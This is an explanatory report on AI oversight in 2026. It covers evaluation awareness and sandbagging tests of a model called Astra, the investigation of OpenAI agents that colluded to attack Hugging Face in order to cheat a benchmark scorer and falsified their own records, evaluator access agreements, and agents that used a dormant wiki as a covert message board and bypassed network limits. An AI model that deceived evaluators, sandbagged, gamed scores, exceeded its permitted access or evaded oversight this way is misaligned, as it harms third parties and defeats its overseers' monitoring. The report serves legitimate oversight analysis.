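Apollo found much higher rates for Astra. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo tested a nearly final version in six environments designed to elicit deception or sabotage. The possibility of being in an evaluation came up in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, an older model, at the high setting. Apollo could not make the more useful comparison with Sol because it never had access to Sol's chain of thought.

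In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment, because of the model's evaluation awareness and the three-day testing period. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes a similar statement by Apollo about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI.

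Sol's results allow a rough check on how much test recognition could explain. Suppose that Astra would have falsified labels as often as Sol whenever it did not recognise the test, and never when it did. To get Astra's overall rate of 0.17%, the share of unrecognised runs would have to be

0.17% ÷ 36% ≈ 0.5%

Astra would therefore have to recognise the test in about 99.5% of runs, roughly twice the highest rate at which it mentioned evaluation in any of Apollo's tests. Either it usually recognised tests without mentioning them, or it also behaves better for some other reason. For example, OpenAI's training may have worked, though perhaps better in situations that resemble tests than in others.

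AISI faced the opposite problem, because Astra behaved badly in its tests. These were simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies.

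If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing real is at stake, AISI's result is much weaker evidence of danger. However, AISI noted that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before taking unauthorised actions. A model that behaves badly only when it believes it is in a simulation is safe only if it can tell simulations from real environments. When OpenAI published the card, AISI was still investigating how far Astra's belief that nothing real was at stake influenced its actions. In separate tests, AISI found no unprompted sabotage of AI safety research.

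### Models that underperform on tests

A model that recognises a capability test could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging could mislead an overseer more than ordinary misconduct would, because company safety plans use capability scores to decide which safeguards a model needs.

To test whether it could detect sandbagging, OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Both complied, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor built for the purpose caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's when the instructions also told the models to avoid detection. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model sandbagged in secret.

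These experiments measure what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI did not report that Astra sandbagged without being told to. When OpenAI only told Astra about the monitor in this test, the monitor was about as effective as before. Part of the weakness also predates Astra, since the first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught almost no sandbagging by either model on the multiple-choice questions, whatever the instructions.

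The possibility of sandbagging makes low scores less reliable but does not affect high ones, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks. OpenAI's finding that Astra has critical cyber capabilities is therefore secure. Its finding that Astra is below the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement is less certain, because a model hiding some of its ability could get the same scores.

On a biology test of predicting which proteins will bind to a target, Astra scored 0.0%, down from Sol's 7.6%. A version of Astra without the usual refusals also scored 0.0%. OpenAI is retiring the test because of design flaws but did not explain the drop. A flaw in the test may well be responsible, but readers cannot tell from the score alone whether the cause was a flaw, inability or deliberate failure.

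### How recognised tests weaken a clean result

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 300 times and observes no misbehaviour. If the model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out any value of p that would make this chance less than 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.99%

The evaluator can conclude that the model misbehaves in at most about 1% of runs. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

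Now suppose that the model recognised the test in 240 of the runs. It might have behaved well in those only because it knew it was in a test. If the evaluator counts them for nothing, 60 runs remain:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.9%

The results are as clean as before, but the evaluator can now rule out only rates above about 5%. Over 10,000 real tasks, the upper limit on expected cases rises from 100 to 500.

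The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and equally likely to produce misbehaviour, and that the 60 remaining runs resemble real use. It also assumes that the evaluator detects every case of misbehaviour and every run in which the model recognised the test. Most of these assumptions are too generous, but discarding all 240 recognised runs is probably too strict, since some models may behave the same way in a test as elsewhere.

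One can relax two of them with a more general formula. If n is the number of runs, a the share in which the model recognised the test and d the share of misbehaviour that the evaluator detects, then

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ [n × (1 − a) × d]

If the model recognises 80% of 300 runs as tests and the monitor catches half of all misbehaviour, the limit is 3 ÷ (300 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 10%. Less readable reasoning makes this worse because the monitor catches less misbehaviour (a lower *d*) and the recognition rate (*a*) is harder to measure.

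A moderate level of recognition weakens the test result much less. With the 2% recognition rate found at the start of the 2025 experiment, 300 clean runs would give a limit of 1.02%. With the final rate of 20.6%, the limit would be 1.26%. The number of runs does not explain Apollo's caution about Astra. Apollo also did 20,000 runs of the labelling task in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. Discarding half of those runs would raise the limit only from 0.015% to 0.03%.

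The bigger problem is that all those runs came from one kind of simulated task. They can show that misbehaviour is rare in that task, but not how Astra behaves in situations Apollo had no time to build. Repeating the task more times would make the figure more precise but would not solve this problem.

### Rost's claim about disclosure

Publishing more of the model's reasoning and test behaviour may not be enough if neither is fully reliable. Rost divides opacity in AI governance into six forms to explain why disclosure sometimes fails. The last column of the table below applies them to Astra.

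| Form of opacity | Rost's example | Would disclosure cure it? | Counterpart in Astra's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Trade secrets in sentencing software | Yes | OpenAI keeps the raw reasoning from users |
| Complexity | More than 1,250 AI medical devices under one regulator | Partly | Staff cannot read every transcript |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies that turn European law into technical rules | Partly | No clear counterpart |
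| Epistemic | Inspectors can count centrifuges but not AI capabilities | No | Tests cannot prove that an ability is absent |
| Adversarial | Models that detect AISI's tests and adjust | No | Astra may recognise a test |
| Self-referential | Companies that write and judge their own commitments | No | OpenAI sets its own limit on lost monitorability |

Rost's main distinction is whether the thing being examined adapts to the examination. A trade secret does not change when a court orders its release, but a model that recognises an evaluation may change the behaviour that the evaluator wants to observe. Rost is inconsistent about epistemic opacity. His text groups it with the forms that better information or institutions can address, but his table marks disclosure as insufficient.

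Rost also claims that opacity changes in kind as AI systems become more capable than their overseers. He acknowledges that his evidence is thin. He was the only rater of the six governance arrangements he compared, and one of them, nuclear inspection, is only an analogy. Weak institutions and strong models also occur together in his sample. Voluntary company commitments cover the most capable models and perform worst, but they might perform badly with any technology because nobody can enforce them. Rost finds that without that case, the apparent link between capability and strain would not even support a hypothesis. The American regulator of medical devices shows less strain than the courts that use simple sentencing software, probably because it has legal powers and long experience.

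These caveats weaken the claim about a trend more than the claim that disclosure cannot fix adversarial opacity. The second claim rests on an argument about how models behave and does not depend on his ratings. OpenAI's sandbagging experiments also support it independently. OpenAI had the model, its training records and its raw reasoning, but still could not reliably detect underperformance that it had itself requested, so giving a regulator the same material would not have solved the problem.

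But ordinary secrecy or weak institutions accounted for much of what outsiders lacked in Astra's case. Apollo had only three days and lacked access to Sol's reasoning. Neither limit resulted from Astra's intelligence, and a regulator with the power to demand more time and access could have changed both. Rost suggests that a highly capable system whose opacity was merely proprietary would count against his theory, but such a counterexample is hard to find because he also allows several forms of opacity to occur together.

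Disclosure is also useful when it cannot remove the opacity. OpenAI's figures on evaluation awareness give an overseer reason to put less weight on tests the model passed, and its monitorability tests show which monitors deserve less trust. An overseer who knows that a test is weak can require stronger safeguards or restrict access to the model. Without that information, the overseer might rely on a result that the evaluators themselves considered weak.

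### Four proposed responses

The simplest proposal is to give evaluators the raw chain of thought. They needed it to measure Astra's written evaluation awareness and to compare its reasoning with its actions. Access should include the previous model, so they can tell whether a problem is getting worse. Tiered disclosure would largely address OpenAI's competitive concerns. If the company wants outsiders to rely on summaries, it should at least make sure the summaries are delivered.

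Access to a model's raw reasoning becomes less useful as the model writes less. AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. Access should therefore come with a published monitorability score, so that readers know how far they can rely on the text. OpenAI already publishes such scores, but they depend on the tasks, the monitor and how much the model writes. A single average could hide a serious weakness on one kind of task.

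A monitorability score can also mislead if monitorability changes outside the test. When instructed, Astra could make its reasoning less revealing but not more revealing. A good score may therefore show only how readable the reasoning is when the model has no reason to hide anything. Developers should publish the model's score when it is under pressure to hide its reasoning alongside its ordinary score, and state the score at which they would restrict a model.

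Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts worried about Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that runs information through the same parts of a network repeatedly and can do more computation without writing it out. They were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Such a standard would make companies' scores comparable. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's increased control over its reasoning, but outsiders cannot check this independently.

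Evaluators also need more time for testing. With several weeks, Apollo could have built more realistic environments, varied them and investigated what Astra did when it did not mention a test. OpenAI's simulation of past tasks is one way to make tests more realistic. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mixture of models. Longer testing would delay a release, but three days is very little time to test a model that its developer considers capable of critical cyberattacks.

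The last proposal is to hide the chain of thought from graders during training. A grader is a program or model that scores another model's work, and training reinforces whatever scores well. If the grader can see the chain of thought and penalises bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down but still have them. Hiding the chain of thought removes this incentive and takes nothing away from outsiders, so it is a sensible rule.

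Astra's case suggests that avoiding direct pressure on the chain of thought is not enough. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant pressure of this kind affected the model, yet Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause of this increase, which accompanied a greater ability to work without written reasoning. Developers could report what share of training let a grader see the chain of thought, which would give auditors a figure to check instead of a statement of confidence. They will also need methods that do not depend on what a model writes, such as monitoring its internal activity, which OpenAI is investigating.

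## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, and each was supposed to work alone. Starting on 8 July, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which began on 11 July. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so they could cheat it.

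Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published these figures on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had invited the three investigators onto its premises and chosen which records to give them, and it could remove nonpublic information from what they wrote.

### Who investigated, and what they agreed not to ask

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about risk. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, joined them under contract to METR. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models for the analysis. The investigators valued that use at roughly $400,000.

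On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out:

- message boards that OpenAI's agents had used in training since May
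- the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July
- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

The investigators' report also contains nothing about earlier agent activity on a wiki, which the next section covers.

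This scope is reasonable for finding out what the agents did to Hugging Face. OpenAI chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack took place that day, and the transcripts support that date. But an overseer deciding whether OpenAI should run similar agents again would need answers to most of the excluded questions. The question of a wider pattern became important in November, when California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and the outside investigation cannot provide evidence for or against it.

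### Six days and three sets of records

OpenAI planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with part of the message board and about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full record of the board, which arrived late on the final day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the records were.

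OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August, and this time they tested the records. They took 100 random messages from the board, identified 15 about the attack, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agents for three of the messages. OpenAI later found the agents for six of the 15, then ran a larger test and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators had therefore been trying to explain the attack without most of the evidence, and they noted this in their second draft.

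On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the board. The investigators repeated their test on 100 messages and traced all but one to an agent in their transcripts. If a share *m* of all messages came from agents outside the transcripts, the chance of finding at most one such message in a sample of 100 would be

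(1 − m)¹⁰⁰ + 100m(1 − m)⁹⁹

This falls to 5% when *m* is about 4.7%. The investigators' estimate that they had the agents behind "well over 95%" of the activity is therefore reasonable, although at 95% confidence the sample only just rules out a figure below 95%. Many transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated that a little over 90% of the activity was recorded.

The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, readers of the report would not have known that some of the evidence was unreliable.

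The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days. Most were extremely long, and many ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of ordinary English, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents.

### What they could and could not confirm

The main facts are well supported because the investigators had the messages themselves and could match most of them to the agents that wrote them. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway, often to help other agents. The investigators found no agent that tried to warn a human, though between three and six briefly considered it. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, although the investigators could not rule out a small contribution from other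 models.

The investigators were less certain about the agents' motives and how well they had coordinated, because those findings relied more on the AI analysis. The analysis agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no case of the model lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. The model did tend to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it described an agent submitting malicious code under a harmless label without making clear that this was deceptive. The published account may therefore be too favorable to the agents, or may exaggerate how well they worked together.

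The investigators also could not run experiments on the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody outside the company could test what the model would do under other conditions.

The investigators had only OpenAI's word on some points. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. OpenAI also told them it had chosen 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to an internal system that day. They had agreed not to check this. They found only small and obvious falsifications in the transcripts, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect.

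### How OpenAI edited the report

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information, and the two sides tried to agree on how to describe each redaction. If OpenAI redacted something important and the two sides could not agree on a description, a statement at the top of the report would disclose this. In the published statement, the investigators wrote that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

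Readers learn much more from this statement than they would from silence, because the investigators would have had to write something different if OpenAI had insisted on hiding an important fact. But the statement covers only facts important to the investigators' conclusions, which were confined to the seven questions. A fact about OpenAI's safeguards could be highly relevant to a regulator and still not be covered.

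The report marks a number of redactions. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context on how the internal model was trained and used, citing intellectual property. An overseer would probably want that information most, since it could indicate whether the next model will behave the same way.

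The investigators calculated that technical resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time after they found the message board. They judged this too high and settled on 3–4% of activity, but OpenAI redacted their reasons. The difference matters little, but readers cannot check the reasoning that roughly halved the figure.

OpenAI commented on the drafts in four rounds, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They also disclosed that their decisions about drafting and redaction were influenced by a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but the disclosure suggests that the published tone is milder than it would have been if they had not needed another invitation. A public body with legal powers has less reason to worry about being invited. One such body,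 the European Commission, has made its own requests about the attack.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, drawing partly on the outside findings. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. The simultaneous release therefore does not show that they had approved OpenAI's account.

### METR's work with Anthropic

Earlier, in October 2025, METR assessed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. For that review, METR (2025) received the unredacted report and other internal documents, and interviewed key employees.

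METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again provided the unredacted text and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR could compare the public and private versions and comment on what the public one left out. It judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons given, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements.

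Anthropic had redacted five passages. METR thought that publishing them would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. METR would also have changed the stated reason for the redaction that Anthropic attributed to public safety, because the passage also concerned the company's operational security. These small corrections give readers a much better reason to accept the redactions than the company's own assurance does.

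METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the model was "very low but not negligible". But it was unsure about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, and thought the model might have recognised some of those tests. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of its own employees. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is useful, but it became available only after Anthropic decided to release the model.

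Anthropic gave METR some information in private correspondence that did not appear in any version of the report, and METR's review did not assess whether the company should have published it. In one case METR dropped an objection because of a private explanation, and readers learn only that Anthropic answered the objection.

METR's (2026) review of another Anthropic report, on the risk from automated research, shows that outside criticism can have an effect. METR published its original assessment in May together with an updated one, which anticipated changes to Anthropic's text. It expected Anthropic to make those changes in the public version.

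Separately, David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor agents inside the company. METR (2026) reports that he had substantial access to internal systems and staff. He found several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims in the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time METR announced the result in March. Anthropic received a 26-page report, but even within METR only some staff saw it, in redacted form. The security argument for secrecy is stronger here than in the Hugging Face case.

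METR and Redwood ran a similar test at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they agreed to publish only a broad summary and, unlike in some earlier reviews, could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The two nonprofits were therefore working at OpenAI under different rules at the same time, which suggests that there was no settled standard.

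| | Hugging Face investigation | Opus 4.6 review | Monitoring test at Anthropic | Monitoring test at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Seven agreed questions about one attack | Anthropic's own risk report | Part of the internal monitoring system | Internal monitoring system as of 21 July |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning; nine researchers | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers | Substantial access to systems and staff | Internal code, documentation and some staff |
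| Time on site | Six days | None reported | Three weeks | Three weeks |
| Published at first | Full report with redactions | Full review | Short summary | Broad summary |
| Could the evaluators disclose redactions? | Yes, in agreed wording or a general statement | Yes, and they judged each one | Not stated | No |

### What lets a review correct a company

The choice of scope matters most, because investigators cannot correct a company on a question they have agreed not to ask. Companies have fair reasons to set some limits, since an inquiry into everything would never finish, but they should not decide the scope alone. Evaluators could publish the questions they proposed alongside those the company accepted. Wijk and colleagues came close to this by listing topics from METR's earlier proposal for such investigations that the OpenAI agreement left out.

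Access to raw records lets evaluators test a company's account. In the Hugging Face case, evaluators showed that the first set of transcripts was incomplete by checking it against the messages. A reviewer who works mainly from a company's report can find weak arguments, as METR did with Anthropic, but is much less likely to discover an incident that the company overlooked or left out.

The investigators' time and their right to say what was missing seem to have reinforced each other. OpenAI at first declined to assemble a broader set of records because doing so would take too long, and the investigators agreed to proceed on condition that they could describe the gaps. OpenAI supplied a much fuller set after the investigators' second draft noted that they had records of only a minority of the activity. A company has a good reason to fill a gap if it knows that readers will otherwise hear about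 it, though OpenAI may simply have wanted a better report. This right places little burden on a company, since an evaluator can disclose that something is missing without revealing what it is.

Control of publication is a harder problem because companies do have secrets to protect. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the information companies consider valuable can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk. A company allowed to redact intellectual property can therefore remove evidence of danger even when it acts in good faith. It would help if an outside arbiter privately read the disputed passages, as a judge does in an in-camera review.

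Funding affects which evaluators can risk being critical. METR takes no payment for these assessments, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Few evaluators have that much funding. But even a well-funded evaluator that takes no payment from the company depends on it for further access, as the investigators' admission shows.

Evaluators also need to return to check a company's fixes. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness they found that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when they published.

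### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. As written, the pledges would address access and publication, which had varied most across earlier reviews. The chief executives did not settle who would choose the questions the evaluators investigate.

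At the end of the month, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that included working with an independent external auditor or evaluator but did not specify how the reviews should work. Meanwhile, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter setting out minimum conditions for such reviews, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

The promise on publication soon weakened. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic's talks with some of them seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought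 only to redact confidential information, not to approve full texts, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Faculty directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. The appointment does not meet the standard set by the open letter's signatories, who wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. If Faculty counts as a new evaluator, Anthropic can also approve its reports. Faculty's staff may well be honest and competent, but an overseer should give less weight to favorable findings from a business partner whose report needed the company's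 approval.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which gives a METR team employee-level access, looks considerably stronger. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions to the decision in October. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is right that a team of six will have to leave a lot unexamined. The team can still investigate a few questions thoroughly, provided that it chooses them itself and reports which areas it did not reach.

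METR is also investigating incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found four such incidents after scanning roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One happened in January and went undiscovered until August. An outside team might have missed it too, but the delay shows why evaluators should be able to search the records, not only examine incidents a company has already found.

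#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI approves which staff it may speak to and may withhold some information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
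| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The programme gives outsiders much more than a few days of testing before a release. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months, compared with the three days it had for GPT-6 Astra. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for keeping the final say over much of what the assessors examine. This criticism is fair about the overall scope, but less fair about the work within the chosen training run, where METR can set its own priorities.

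Apollo's publication terms improve on those of the summer's monitoring test. The terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow OpenAI to request the redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Readers would then know that a gap exists, though perhaps not how serious it is.

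Assessors have much less access than employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

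The restriction on conversations is more worrying because, in the weeks before, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what the employees shared. Either way, staff who have seen colleagues dismissed may be reluctant to volunteer information, and an evaluator with a list of approved contacts will find it hard to learn what other employees know.

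None of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi notes. An evaluator could find that a model behaves acceptably without learning whether the company ran the tests it had promised or overruled its own staff. The second stage of Transluce's work, planned to last about eight weeks in early 2027, may come closer because it would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

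## The wiki incident and the reporting rule that followed

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had found a way to communicate on other people's websites, and the company did not tell the public. From May 2026, agents working on ordinary web-search tasks used DSEWiki, a dormant German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board. Four outside researchers found traces of this activity in late August, and they and Reuters reported it on 4 September. Twelve days later, OpenAI released a framework for reporting such incidents.

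The fullest account is collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and colleagues Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. They could read what the agents wrote on the wiki, but not the agents' chains of thought, which only OpenAI has. Their evidence of what the agents did is therefore much stronger than their evidence of why the agents did it.

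### A message board on a dormant wiki

The agents had to look up facts on the web under time limits. A task usually had five questions. In one example, the agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes in which it could search but did not know the next question. After that it had about a minute for each question. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that could read those answers, or learn the next question early, had a large advantage.

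OpenAI meant the agents to read the internet but not write to it. Its controls seem to have blocked the kind of web request that normally submits text but allowed the kind that normally fetches a page. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains that the wiki's software, which is more than 20 years old, accepts edits through either kind. An agent could therefore change a page while appearing only to read it.

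The table below lists the wiki's dates and the public events that followed. Most of the wiki's dates come from the first version of collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents first try to edit a public wiki |
| 24 May | Agents make their first successful edit on DSEWiki and begin posting useful links |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and starts deleting them |
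| 16 June | Agents begin messaging each other directly; about 13,000 edits follow within a week |
| 21 June | Internet addresses registered to OpenAI first visit the wiki |
| 22 June | The edits stop, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July |
| 26 June | 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visit on one day |
| 9–13 July | Other OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face (the outside investigators put the start at 11 July) |
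| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports on Hugging Face, with no explicit mention of the wiki |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges that it had not publicly disclosed the episode |
| 16 September | OpenAI releases its reporting framework |

Besides sharing answers, the agents tried to get around the site's moderators and OpenAI's network restrictions. On 19 June, one of them noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. The next day an agent posted a way to bypass the network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. Agents also impersonated moderators and tried to plant code in the site's pages. Mint's *OpenAI bots took control of German website, found ways to bypass restrictions*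 reports that Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, told Reuters that some of this amounted to attempted hacking, though OpenAI disagreed.

Published counts of the activity differ. The researchers' latest figures are about 18,000 posts on all the sites they examined, including about 17,000 edits on DSEWiki, and more than 3,700 agent names. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, while ABC Color's *Agentes de OpenAI usaron una web alemana para comunicarse entre ellos* (2026) gives 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. These lower figures probably reflect earlier versions of the data or stricter rules for attributing an edit to an agent. The number of names is only a rough guide to the number of agents, since the agents named themselves.

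Almost all the activity on DSEWiki was over by 22 June, but there was a last burst in July. Accounts that give a period of nearly two months include that burst, counting from the first attempted edit on another wiki to the last edit on 2 July.

### How the researchers linked the agents to OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, the four researchers looked for signs that other AI agents had been active on the internet. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of software might accept changes through requests meant for reading. Its answer included early wikis, and a follow-up question produced the name of the software family that DSEWiki uses. The wiki keeps a public edit history, so the researchers could rebuild most of the pages the moderator had deleted.

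About half the agents used names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". A prankster could have done the same, so the server records are better evidence. They show that 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where OpenAI runs many of its models. Azure has many other customers, but within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received requests from addresses that OpenAI lists for its page-fetching tool.

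The researchers also had to rule out that an OpenAI customer was running the agents. They argue that running thousands of agents for six weeks would be unusual and expensive for anyone outside an AI company, and that OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked at least one of the attacks the agents attempted. They also could not find the tasks in any public test. The agents could still have belonged to a customer with a large budget. OpenAI did not at first confirm that the agents were its own, but it settled that question on 5 September when it acknowledged the episode, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports.

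Other people soon found more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German researcher, gave the published data to his own agent and had it search for the same odd names and phrases. Volunteers traced likely activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds were a few posts, and the volunteers could not connect most of the sites to a particular company.

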